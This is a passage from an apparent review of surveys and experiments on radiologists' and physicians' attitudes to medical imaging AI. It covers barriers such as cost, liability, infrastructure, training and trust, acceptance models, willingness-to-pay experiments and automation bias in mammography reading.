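There is still a plausible reason why people who buy imaging AI would put cost first. A lawsuit over a missed finding may never come, but a licence fee comes every year. In the 2024 European survey, only 9% of respondents said their department had a dedicated budget for AI, while 62% said it had none and 29% did not know. The US breast radiologists, 56% of whom used AI-based detection software, named cost more often than any other group in the table. (Nenow and colleagues report no figure for law, so their survey does not show that cost outranks it.)

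One result from 2019 counts against this explanation. Huisman and colleagues found no characteristic that predicted which respondents named cost. Radiologists in private centres, who might be expected to watch prices more closely, did not name it significantly more often than those in university hospitals. But few radiologists had bought any AI by then, so a difference may have appeared later.

The same analysis did find characteristics that predicted whether respondents named ethical and legal issues. It used logistic regression, which estimates how one characteristic relates to an answer when others, such as age and type of hospital, are held equal. The result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an answer in two groups, where the odds are the share who gave the answer divided by the share who did not. Respondents with intermediate knowledge of AI had 2.9 times the comparison group's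 odds of naming ethical and legal issues. If half of the comparison group named them, about 74% of those with intermediate knowledge would have done so. The odds ratio for advanced knowledge was almost the same, and respondents outside Europe had 1.7 times the odds of those in Europe.

People who study AI probably learn about its legal problems. If so, a high percentage for "legal issues" may partly reflect how well informed the respondents are, and a low one may mean that they have not thought about the matter. Respondents can also be aware of legal problems without knowing the law. Of the AI users in the 2024 European survey, only 29% said they were familiar with the medical-device classification of their tools and the requirements for monitoring them after sale, so some of the 44% who named legal issues may not have read the relevant rules.

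US physicians also care about legal liability, though the evidence comes from a narrower question. The American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% of physicians put them at the top; random answers would have given 4.0 and 14%. Monitoring of products after sale followed at 3.4, and more oversight of AI-enabled devices at 3.6. The lead is modest, and because the list contained only regulatory actions, the survey doesn't show whether physicians would prefer clear liability rules or a lower price.

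### Infrastructure and training

In Nigeria, the absence of clear regulatory frameworks ranked ninth of ten barriers, at 41%. Poor infrastructure, which the questionnaire explained as power, equipment and space, ranked second at 71%, and a separate item on unreliable internet got 46%. Rabiu and colleagues explain this order with the example of a triage program for CT scans, which can be 95% accurate on a test set and still be worthless if the hospital's image archive cannot receive its marks or a power cut shuts down the workstation. Doctors who cannot run the program have little reason to worry about who is liable for its errors.

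Regulation ranked low in Nigeria, but 41% of the health workers surveyed named it. That is close to the 44% who named legal issues in Europe, where legal issues ranked second. The Nigerian respondents named more barriers, about 5.6 each. Legal issues made up about 24% of all the barriers selected in Europe, whereas regulation made up about 7% in Nigeria, or 17% if we add the item on ethical concerns, which also mentioned liability. Legal concerns therefore seem to be a smaller part of the Nigerian respondents' worries. Most of these respondents were not imaging specialists, so their answers describe obstacles to medical AI in general.

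Infrastructure is also a problem in richer countries. In 2019, 35% of the international respondents named limits in their hospital's digital infrastructure, and the odds of naming them were little more than half as high in non-academic and private centres as in university hospitals. This is probably because radiologists in university hospitals were more likely to have tried connecting AI software to existing systems and found it difficult, as their computers are unlikely to be worse.

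In the US breast-imaging survey, 62% called software integration a barrier. In the 2022 European survey, 276 radiologists had used AI in clinical practice. Of these, 18% reported major problems with integration, 45% reported none, and 38% skipped the question. Of those who answered, 28% reported major problems. This is well below the US figure, but the European question went only to radiologists who had got a program running, so it would have missed those whose hospitals gave up partway through installation.

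In Nigeria, 85% of respondents cited lack of training, the most common barrier, but 63% felt adequately prepared to use AI, so at least 48% said both. They may have been thinking of their colleagues, or have wanted more training despite feeling prepared. In Turkey, 72% of radiologists had no formal training in AI. In the US, 27% of physicians had none, but only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot" from any source, and 92% wanted more.

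The Indian survey suggests that training would help some clinicians more than others. Half of the 179 dermatologists who did not use AI said they lacked training or were unsure how to use it. The share was 64% among those with more than 20 years of practice and 44% among the rest. Dermatologists with up to five years of practice were more likely to have tried AI tools and been unimpressed (23%, versus 10% of the others), and training in the same tools would do little for them. Most of the AI users relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly to summarise research and prepare academic work, so these complaints are weak evidence about software that analyses skin images.

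### Accuracy and trust

In a survey of Indian dermatologists, 64% of AI users and 66% of non-users worried about misdiagnosis. Experience with chatbots apparently did not remove this fear, though a survey at one point in time cannot show whether individual users changed their minds. Users were more likely than non-users to worry about patients diagnosing themselves with AI (73% and 54%), and the difference remained after Sengupta and colleagues adjusted for experience and academic work. This may be because users have seen how convincing a chatbot's wrong answers can sound.

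The breast radiologists' distrust was more specific. Asked where AI-based detection software gave the most false alarms, 76% named surgical scars and 69% named benign calcifications, which are harmless specks of calcium. Yet 65% said the software increased cancer detection, and 39% said it reduced recalls of patients for further tests. These are the respondents' impressions, which Nenow and colleagues did not check against patients' outcomes.

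In the 2022 European survey, 76% of 185 users of diagnostic AI said it was reliable and 17% disagreed. However, only 44% recorded discrepancies between the software and the radiologist, and 30% regularly compared the software's accuracy with the final diagnosis in the patient's record. Many of the others probably judged reliability from their impressions in daily work.

The Turkish results have the same weakness. Of the 93 radiologists who had used AI, 88 called it reliable or very reliable. Forty-one had noticed at least one disagreement with the software, and 37 of them considered the radiologist's reading correct. They may have been right, but they were comparing the software with members of their own profession. Emergency radiologists were less trusting: 33% felt uncomfortable relying on AI for a diagnosis and only 13% felt very comfortable.

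In Australia and New Zealand, 64% of respondents wanted AI for disease screening to perform better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted this of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. Among radiologists and radiation oncologists, 31% wanted decision support to perform better than even the best specialist. Respondents may have set a higher standard for decision support because a specialist has little use for a second opinion that is no better than their own, even though the specialist can catch the AI's errors.

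The American Medical Association asked physicians to rate 21 conditions for adopting AI, and 88% called it important that a trusted body validates the software's safety and efficacy and monitors it over time. In the 2024 European survey, only 35% named lack of validation as a barrier. The American physicians could rate every condition as important, and majorities did so for 19 of the 21, whereas the Europeans chose a few main barriers from a list. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Americans care more about evidence.

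### Who should answer for an error

Turkish and European radiologists appear to disagree about liability. In Turkey, 61% of respondents held software developers responsible for errors made by AI. In the 2024 European survey, only 12% chose developers, and most chose either radiologists alone or shared responsibility.

Respondents to the European questionnaire predicted who will take legal responsibility for the output of AI systems in the next five to ten years, whereas Eren Güzel and Bozer asked about responsibility for errors that AI systems cause. A radiologist could consistently believe that the developer is to blame for a program's mistake and that the radiologist who signed the report will be held liable. Zanardo and colleagues blur this distinction when they write in their discussion that 45% of respondents "call for" radiologists to be responsible, since a respondent who expects radiologists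 to bear the liability may strongly object to it.

The margin of error for the Turkish figure is about 6 points, too small to explain the gap. Inexperience might explain part of it, because 62% of the Turkish radiologists had never used an AI tool, and people who have never had to accept or reject a program's finding may think the program works more independently of them than it does. Eren Güzel and Bozer do not report whether users and non-users answered differently. They also report only the share of respondents who named developers, so it is unclear how many of the other 39% would have divided responsibility.

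European opinion on who would take responsibility has been fairly stable. In 2018, 41% expected radiologists alone to take responsibility, 41% expected shared responsibility and 10% named developers. By 2024, each share had changed by at most about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In Australia and New Zealand, specialists ranked liability for machine errors second among their concerns in 2019, and dermatologists ranked it first. Scheetz and colleagues also report that respondents wanted clearer rules on the responsibilities of clinicians who use AI.

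### US physicians from 2023 to 2026

The American Medical Association has repeated its survey of physicians. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. The 81% includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, while 72% named at least one use.

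| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one listed purpose | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI uses their practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Report no use | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Use AI for assistive diagnosis | Not reported | 12% | 17% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |

A rise from 38% to 72% is very large, and changes in the questionnaire are unlikely to explain most of it. But the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 in 2026, so physicians had more ways to count as users. Unlike the earlier results, those from 2026 also include people who did not finish the questionnaire. The American Medical Association warns against strict comparison, and notes that physicians may also have become better at recognising AI in software they already had.

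Most of the growth came from work with text. The share of physicians who used AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39% in two years. Assistive diagnosis, the category closest to imaging AI, rose by only 5 points, though chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in samples of this size. The category is also broad. A family doctor who asks a chatbot for possible causes of a rash could select it, and so could a radiologist who uses a nodule detector. The published results do not report radiologists separately, so the 17% is a poor estimate of how many doctors use AI to read images. Use may increase, since 45% of the physicians who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice already used it or expected to by the end of 2026.

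Physicians also wanted a say in choosing tools. Of those who answered, 55% wanted their practice to consult them about AI and another 30% wanted responsibility for introducing it. When asked what they look for before using a tool, they most often chose peer-reviewed literature (50%) and US clinical trials (40%), though only 422 people answered this question. Recommendations from colleagues and leaders mattered less. Of ten aspects of medical practice, privacy was the only one that more physicians expected AI to harm than to help. With tools from their own institution, 42% worried about patients' privacy, compared with 71% for other tools.

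The 2026 questionnaire added questions about the loss of skills. 88% of respondents were concerned, including those with only mild concern. On a five-point scale, 70% chose one of the top two levels of concern for current students and residents, 40% for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. Respondents may be too confident about their own skills, but the difference could also be reasonable, because an experienced doctor has already learned to do the work without AI and a trainee might never learn. It fits this explanation that physicians in their first ten years of practice were more worried about their own skills than those with over 30 years (35% and 21%).

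### European radiology from 2018 to 2024

The ESR surveys also show AI use rising from 20% in 2018 to 40% in 2022 and 48% in 2024, though the underlying numbers make the increase from 2022 to 2024 less convincing.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members invited | 24,000 | 27,700 | 28,000 |
| Completed surveys | 675 | 690 | 572 |
| Respondents who had used AI in clinical practice | 138 | 276 | 274 |
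| All other respondents | 537 | 414 | 298 |

The number of AI users who replied was almost the same in 2022 and 2024, and the percentage rose because fewer non-users replied. AI use may well have spread in those two years, with some former non-users replying as users while others lost interest in surveys. But the numbers would be the same if use had stayed constant and non-users had grown tired of questionnaires about AI. The increase since 2018 is more credible because the number of users who replied doubled while the number of invitations grew by only 15%.

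The wording and the mix of respondents also changed. The 2018 and 2024 questionnaires covered current use, while the 2022 one covered practical experience, which could include past use. In 2018, 98% of respondents were radiologists or radiology residents. By 2024 that share had fallen to 76%, mostly because radiographers could now take part. Radiographers may use different software from radiologists.

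Respondents became more pessimistic about workload. In 2018, 38% expected AI to reduce the total reporting workload and 37% expected the workload to increase. By 2024, only 32% expected a reduction and 47% an increase. This may be because many radiologists had not seen AI reduce their work. In the 2022 survey, 70% of those who used AI to help with diagnosis had seen no significant reduction in their workload, and 23% had seen one. Triage programs did slightly better, with 23% of users calling them very helpful in reducing workload and 62% moderately helpful.

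This experience may also help explain why so few respondents wanted to buy AI products. In 2022, 13% of all respondents said they intended to acquire a certified AI product, 53% said they did not and 34% did not answer. Those who said no gave reasons such as doubts about the products' added value and advertised performance, and worries about extra work. A radiologist without control over a budget might also have said no, so the 13% is not a reliable estimate of how many would like to use AI. The share of respondents planning to start using AI was 30% in 2018 and 25% in 2024.

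The series cannot show how the ranking of barriers changed. Zanardo and colleagues write that "the previous" survey had found similar barriers, such as cost and lack of validation. They may mean the 2018 survey, with which they compare their results elsewhere, but none of that survey's 15 questions about AI concerned barriers.

### Fear and openness in 2019

*An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists*, the first paper from the 2019 survey, reports that 38% of respondents feared replacement by AI and 48% had an "open and proactive" attitude towards it. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the answers.

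The 38% combines the 13% of respondents who said AI puts the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger with the 25% who said it might. Asked for their reasons, 82% of this group said the radiologist's role would change without disappearing, and 10% expected full replacement. About 4% of all respondents therefore expected AI to replace radiologists completely, a more accurate figure for that view than 38%.

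Respondents counted as open to AI only if they answered "yes", rather than "maybe", to all four questions: whether radiologists should lead the development of AI, whether they would use it in the clinic, whether they would like to work with data scientists on an algorithm, and whether they planned to learn about AI even if nobody required it. Between 70% and 85% of respondents said yes to each question. Someone who was eager to use AI but didn't want to help build it would not have counted as open.

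The regression linked both attitudes to self-rated knowledge of AI. Respondents with basic knowledge had 1.56 times the odds of seeing the job as in danger, while those with intermediate or advanced knowledge had about 0.4 times the odds. For openness, the odds ratios were 0.58 for basic knowledge, 11.65 for intermediate and 17.65 for advanced. Odds ratios this large can exaggerate the difference in likelihood. If 10% of the comparison group were open, an odds ratio of 11.65 would mean that 56% of those with intermediate knowledge were open, which is 5.6 times the share.

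Huisman and colleagues conclude that more training may help adoption, because basic knowledge of AI was associated with fear and more advanced knowledge with openness. But people who had only heard of AI were also more open, with an odds ratio of 4.78, so openness would have to rise when people first hear of AI, fall when they learn the basics and rise again when they learn more. The odds ratios may instead have different comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval for intermediate knowledge is wide (4.25 to 31.92), as one would expect if the comparison group were the 47 respondents who had never heard of AI. The interval for basic knowledge (0.41 to 0.83) is so narrow that it probably comes from a comparison with a larger group. If so, the odds ratios can't be compared directly, and the dip in openness at basic knowledge may not exist.

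The link between openness and the higher levels of knowledge is strong enough to hold despite this problem, but it is unclear which leads to the other. Radiologists who like the idea of AI will read more about it, and one of the four questions used to define openness was about plans to learn.

In the 2019 survey, the odds that radiologists saw their jobs as in danger fell by about a quarter with every ten years of age, perhaps because older radiologists expected to retire before AI could replace them. In Nigeria, by contrast, fear of displacement grew with experience, from an average of 2.9 on a five-point scale among those with up to five years of practice to 3.7 among those with more than 20. Rabiu and colleagues recommend that hospitals involve senior clinicians in designing AI tools. In Europe, the 2019 results would suggest involving younger radiologists first.

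## How attitudes relate to willingness to adopt and collaborate

A radiologist may use imaging AI every day despite seeing unclear law as a barrier, or have no interest in it despite reporting no barriers. To learn whether attitudes affect adoption, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Several teams have tried this, but mostly for beliefs about usefulness, workload and job security. There is much less evidence on whether clinicians concerned about missing standards or unclear law are less willing to use the software.

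### The technology acceptance model

A common starting point is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people use some computer programs at work and ignore others. In this model, people intend to use a program if they expect it to help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and to take little effort (perceived ease of use), and this intention leads them to use it. Perceived ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because a program that seems easier to use also seems more useful.

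In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two co-authors combined this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It keeps usefulness and effort as predictors of intention and adds social influence, such as what a head of department thinks of the software. Supporting conditions, such as training and compatible computers, affect use directly, because radiologists who want to use a program still can't if the hospital hasn't bought it. Researchers who study medical AI often add trust and perceived risk.

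Researchers can't observe perceived usefulness directly, so they usually ask respondents to rate several statements about it and combine the ratings. A respondent who rates three statements 5, 6 and 7 out of 7 would get an average score of 6. The researchers check that the ratings rise and fall together, because if they don't, the statements probably measure different things.

They then estimate a path coefficient for each arrow in the model. If the coefficient from usefulness to intention is 0.5, respondents who score one standard deviation higher on usefulness will score, on average, half a standard deviation higher on intention than others with the same scores on everything else. If ease of use has a coefficient of 0.1 on intention and 0.4 on usefulness, its total effect on intention is 0.1 directly plus 0.4 × 0.5 through usefulness, or 0.3.

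The word "effect" overstates the evidence here, because the direction of each arrow comes from the theory, and the same survey answers often fit just as well with an arrow reversed. For example, a radiologist who has already decided to use a program may come to describe it as useful.

### Usefulness and fear of replacement

*Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also relates beliefs to acceptance, but with odds ratios instead of path coefficients. Its data come from the same survey of 3,666 Chinese residents as *The price of pressure*. The residents rated one statement per belief on a seven-point scale. Of them, 73% agreed that AI helps to optimise diagnostic results and reduce errors, 30% that it will reduce the demand for radiologists, and 78% that radiologists should embrace AI and make good use of it. The paper treats this last answer as the intention to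 use AI.

The table gives odds ratios for accepting AI from two models, one without the residents' beliefs about usefulness and demand and one with them.

| Characteristic or belief | Model without beliefs | Model with beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Has used AI at work | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Works more than 48 hours a week | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| Has symptoms of burnout | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Feels supported by the training programme | 1.22 | 1.14 |
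| Considers AI useful | – | 5.97 |
| Expects AI to reduce demand for radiologists | – | 0.81 |

Among these residents, fear of replacement only weakly predicted who accepts AI. The odds ratios for usefulness and fear almost certainly apply to each extra point on the seven-point scale, because the paper lists no comparison group for them and their confidence intervals are narrow. If half of the residents who rate AI's usefulness at 4 accept AI, about 86% of otherwise similar residents who rate it at 5 would. One extra point of fear would lower acceptance only from 50% to 45%. Going from the lowest to the highest level of fear multiplies the odds of acceptance by 0.28, which is a smaller drop than rating usefulness one point lower, which multiplies them by 0.17.

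The difference between the two beliefs is probably smaller than these figures suggest. People who tend to agree with any statement would agree both that AI is useful and that radiologists should embrace it, which inflates the odds ratio for usefulness. They would also agree that AI will reduce demand, which hides part of any link between fear and rejection. The measure of intention is also weak, because a resident can believe that radiologists should embrace AI without planning to use it.

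The residents' experience with AI fits the acceptance model fairly well. Those who had used AI at work were more likely to consider it useful and less likely to expect lower demand for radiologists. Once the model includes these beliefs, most of the difference in acceptance between users and non-users disappears. This could be because using AI changes beliefs, which then change acceptance, or because residents who already liked AI sought it out. The questionnaire had no statements about standards, law or staffing, so the model doesn't show whether those concerns matter.

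### Choosing between hypothetical tools

Clinicians given a list of barriers can object to all of them. In a discrete choice experiment, they instead choose between hypothetical tools that differ in several features, so they usually have to give up some of one feature to get more of another. For example, a radiologist might choose between a tool that halves reading time for €9 per scan and one that cuts it by a tenth for €3, or reject both.

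In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (2022), von Wedel and Hagist gave 114 German radiologists ten such choices each. The tools differed in their maker, task, quality, time savings and price. From the choices, von Wedel and Hagist estimated how much each feature adds to the value of a tool, which economists call its utility. The probability that a radiologist prefers a tool to no tool is then

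probability = 1 / (1 + e^(utility of no tool − utility of the tool))

A tool that finds abnormalities the radiologist would miss had a utility 0.484 higher than one that finds only what the radiologist would find. Making the reading 50% faster instead of 10% faster added 0.829, and each extra euro per scan subtracted 0.1607. Dividing the first two values by the third shows that the better quality was worth €3.01 per scan and the time savings €5.16. Von Wedel and Hagist report €1.51 and €2.46 because they compare each level with the average level instead of the lowest. For comparison, German statutory insurance paid about €65 for a CT scan. The type of company behind the tool made no significant difference.

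Time savings mattered more than quality to these radiologists, but they were choosing only among tools that were at least as good as a radiologist. Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include worse tools, but dropped them because experts in the preliminary interviews avoided such tools whatever else they offered. The result therefore doesn't show that the radiologists cared more about speed than accuracy.

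The experiment's main result, an 81% probability of adopting a tool, is probably too high. By the formula that von Wedel and Hagist use elsewhere in the paper, it applies to a free tool with average features, but every tool in the experiment cost at least €3. The same estimates give 62% for an average tool at €6, 88% for the most attractive tool at €3 and 25% for the least attractive at €9. Respondents were also more cautious about their real plans, with only 35% intending to invest in AI, 18% not intending to and 46% unsure.

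Trust in AI, self-rated knowledge of it and current use made no significant difference to the choices, though an experiment with 114 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The sample may also lean towards people interested in AI, since it is about 1% of Germany's fully trained radiologists.

A newer experiment, *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* (Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, 2024), did include less accurate tools. It surveyed 82 Australian professionals who plan radiotherapy, which includes outlining the healthy organs near a tumour. The tools had no price, so the results are in minutes saved per patient. Respondents would have wanted to save 111 minutes to accept a tool that outlines organs less precisely than a person does. The exact figure is an extrapolation, because the largest saving on offer was 60 minutes, but it implies that no tool in the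 experiment saved enough time to make up for lower precision.

Respondents would have accepted planning that took 59 minutes longer to get a basic explanation of the software's reasoning, and 56 minutes longer to get an in-depth one. They would have accepted a tool that works without a clinician's approval if it saved 32 minutes. The best-fitting model divided respondents into two groups. Time savings made no significant difference to the smaller group, about a quarter of respondents, which cared most about in-depth explanations and a clinician's approval. These preferences concern treatment planning, so they may not apply to diagnosis.

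*Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022) reports an experiment closer to everyday image reading. Of 150 US radiologists invited, 66 took part, a much higher response rate than in most of the surveys above. They preferred software that detects 94% of cancers, marks fewer than a quarter of examinations, and shows its marks only after the radiologist has finished an independent reading. Between 46% and 60% intended to adopt any of the tools on offer, while another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic but put off by certain features. For this second group, product design matters more than general attitudes to AI.

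According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, the researchers suggested that radiologists may be cautious about AI because large population studies of older detection software failed to reproduce the benefits found in early experiments.

None of these experiments included liability. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 discrete choice experiments on medical AI. Five experiments with patients or the public included responsibility, and it was the most important feature in two of them, from Denmark and Singapore. No experiment with clinicians included it. In many surveys clinicians call liability a problem, but no experiment in this review measured how much accuracy, time or money they would give up to be rid of it.

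### What radiologists want from explanations

The Australian professionals valued explanations at almost an hour per patient, but radiologists elsewhere have given less consistent answers. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents from hospitals in one metropolitan area. Forty-two of the 46 said software must be explainable before they can trust it. Yet most also said software without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists.

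These answers are compatible if respondents would use software they don't fully trust, for example to reorder a queue of scans that they will read anyway. Explanations probably also serve partly as a substitute for evidence of accuracy. When judging the software's output, respondents ranked its performance first, its confidence in the result second and the quality of its explanation third. Most also wanted tests at other hospitals (78%) and on new patients (74%).

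The most popular explanation was that the software bases its output on relevant features of the image. Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the output, came second. Standard scoring systems, such as the scale for grading suspicious findings on mammograms, appealed to 86% of senior radiologists but to no residents. This split is surprising and needs confirmation in a larger survey, because this one included only about 14 senior radiologists. Senior radiologists were also more worried about biased training data (86%, versus 45% of residents), but only half of them thought that explanations would help to reveal the bias.

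The best kind of explanation for an AI's output probably depends on the clinician's work. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing* (2025), a survey of 193 Italian clinicians and medical physicists, respondents in imaging-based specialties preferred to see which parts of an image had influenced the output, while other doctors preferred an explanation in words.

Explanations seem to make clinicians more willing to use AI. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessing how far lung cancer had spread were significantly more willing to adopt software that explained its output than software that did not. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, cites ten studies that connect explanations with trust. In *Implementation of AI in radiology*, 56% of surveyed doctors who order scans said transparency, including disclosure of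 the training data, was important for trust.

Greater willingness to adopt AI is not always good. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice. Adding explanations could therefore lead a hospital's radiologists to use a program more without making them any better at noticing its errors.

### Workload, money and management

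Most clinicians like the idea of AI, so a positive attitude doesn't explain why only some use it. *Acceptance of clinical artificial intelligence among physicians and medical students* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 studies. Of the 45 that covered attitudes, 38 found that more than 60% of respondents were positive, but only 10% to 30% of people in the reviewed studies had used AI. In the paper's own survey of 758 physicians and students in 39 countries, 77% were optimistic about clinical AI and 20% had used it.

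Workload may predict interest in AI better than knowledge does. *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* reports a survey of 47 Swedish breast radiologists, of whom 38 were positive or somewhat positive about AI-supported screening. Those who struggled to find time to read screening images tended to be more positive (correlation 0.37), while self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear connection with attitude. In the 2019 international survey, however, radiologists with more knowledge were more open to AI, and a sample of 47 is too small to overturn that result.

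The Chinese residents who worked more than 48 hours a week were also more likely to accept AI, as were those who often had eye strain. Burnout was associated with lower acceptance, although it often accompanies long hours. Perhaps residents with too many scans see AI as help, while exhausted residents see it as one more thing to learn. If so, departments with severe burnout may need AI the most but be the least enthusiastic about it.

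Willing clinicians also need access to the software. In the Italian survey, the most common reason for not using AI was that the respondent's workplace did not have it, cited by 40% of clinicians but only 12% of medical physicists. Fewer cited lack of training (13% and 8%). Respondents mostly blamed a shortage of money and conservative management, though in private clinics they more often cited the clinic's small size and lack of skilled staff. The researchers recruited through professional associations and snowball sampling, in which respondents pass on the questionnaire, so the percentages may not hold for Italian hospitals in general.

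These answers fit the role of supporting conditions in UTAUT. They also suggest that training has limits, because it may persuade sceptical radiologists that AI is useful but doesn't provide the money for a licence.

The Italian survey also provides rare evidence linking legal concerns to intended behaviour. Of the respondents, 37% were in favour of mentioning AI's predictions in their reports, 23% were against and 40% were unsure. Those against gave uncertainty about liability as one of their reasons. Unclear law might therefore lead some clinicians to leave AI out of their reports without stopping them from using it, which questions about barriers to adoption alone would not reveal.

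### Working with software developers

An Indian survey, like the first Chinese one, found more interest in collaboration than experience of it. Goyal, Sakhi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, surveyed 404 radiologists and residents in June and July 2024. Of these, 306 (76%) were interested in working with software developers, 79 (20%) were not, and 19 (5%) were already doing so.

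Responses to this question may overstate the demand for joint development. The question covered collaborating with developers to learn about AI and introduce it at work, so radiologists who wanted only some training could have said yes. Many would have needed training, since 69% had never attended a session on AI. Goyal and colleagues also received fewer replies than they had hoped and suspect that some radiologists ignored the survey because the subject didn't interest them. The true share of willing radiologists may well be lower than 76%.

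Interest was higher among more experienced trainees. Of the 41 third-year residents, 30 were very interested in learning more about AI, compared with 13 of the 31 first-year residents. Third-year residents may know better which tasks they would like to hand over, but the two groups also started training in different years and may have differed from the beginning.

Respondents in Italy wanted to help develop AI or integrate it into clinical work. One risk they saw was that developers would build AI without knowing how clinicians work. This concern gives clinicians a reason to collaborate even if they are sceptical of existing products, so willingness to help develop AI does not necessarily mean willingness to use those products.

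### Cause and effect

Users of AI often have a better opinion of it than non-users, but this doesn't show that using it changes people's minds. Imagine a hypothetical group of 100 radiologists, with 40 enthusiasts and 60 sceptics. If 30 enthusiasts and 10 sceptics start using AI and nobody changes their opinion, a survey would still find that 75% of users are enthusiasts, compared with 17% of non-users.

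In the German experiment, users and non-users of AI made similar choices between hypothetical tools, which hints that they may want much the same things. However, users were more likely to plan further investment. Experience with AI may have made them more willing to buy more of it, but it is just as plausible that they work in practices with more money or were more willing to buy from the start.

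Researchers could test this better by asking the same clinicians the same questions before and after their department introduces an AI program. Ideally, the department would introduce it for everyone at once, so that the users would not be only the clinicians who were already enthusiastic. Opinions might still change because of news about AI or a new head of department, so the researchers would also need to survey a similar department that had not yet introduced the program. The surveys in this section questioned each respondent only once, so they cannot separate these explanations.

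The studies also measured what people said they would do. Zhang and colleagues note that all the experiments in their review used hypothetical choices, and apparently none checked the choices against later behaviour. In the European surveys, the share using AI in 2024 (48%) was close to the share who used it or planned to in 2018 (50%). The surveys did not follow individuals, so they cannot show whether most of those with plans carried them out, and some of the new users may have had no plans in 2018. A hospital could test whether intentions predict use by asking its radiologists whether they intend to use a new program and, a year later, comparing their answers with the program's record of who opened it.

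## Experiments and trials on diagnostic error with AI

In the first Chinese survey, 56% of clinicians said AI may lead to a wrong or missed diagnosis. Researchers can test this fear more directly than most of the others by giving radiologists scans with a known diagnosis and comparing their accuracy with and without AI.

Radiologists using AI may follow its advice when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Those who rely on AI for years may also become worse at reading scans alone. In experiments, radiologists often follow wrong advice, yet the largest breast-screening studies found more cancers with AI than without it.

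### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends on both the test and how common the disease is.

Suppose a program with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% analyses 10,000 scans, and 1% of the patients have the disease.

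| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disease | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All patients | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. It is this low because healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1. A radiologist who checks these alarms all day might well call the program unreliable, even though it finds nine out of ten cases.

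When the program raises no alarm, it is right 99.9% of the time, so radiologists could easily learn to trust it in those cases. But this figure, the negative predictive value, makes the program look better than it is, because a program that never raised an alarm would still score 99%. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports a similar result from a US study of breast screening. The AI's negative predictive value was almost perfect, but its recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) was nearly double that of radiologists.

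If half of the 10,000 patients had the disease, the same program would raise 4,500 true alarms and 500 false ones, and 90% of its alarms would be correct. Many experiments use test sets with about this proportion of disease, since each radiologist would otherwise have to read thousands of scans to see enough cancers. Such experiments can show how radiologists react to wrong advice, but not how often they would receive it at work.

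### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

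| Radiologists' experience | Correct category after a correct suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the study compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap in accuracy combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same follow-up.

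In a newer experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

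Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data explain the missed cancers. A 6% difference seems too small to explain so many of them. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

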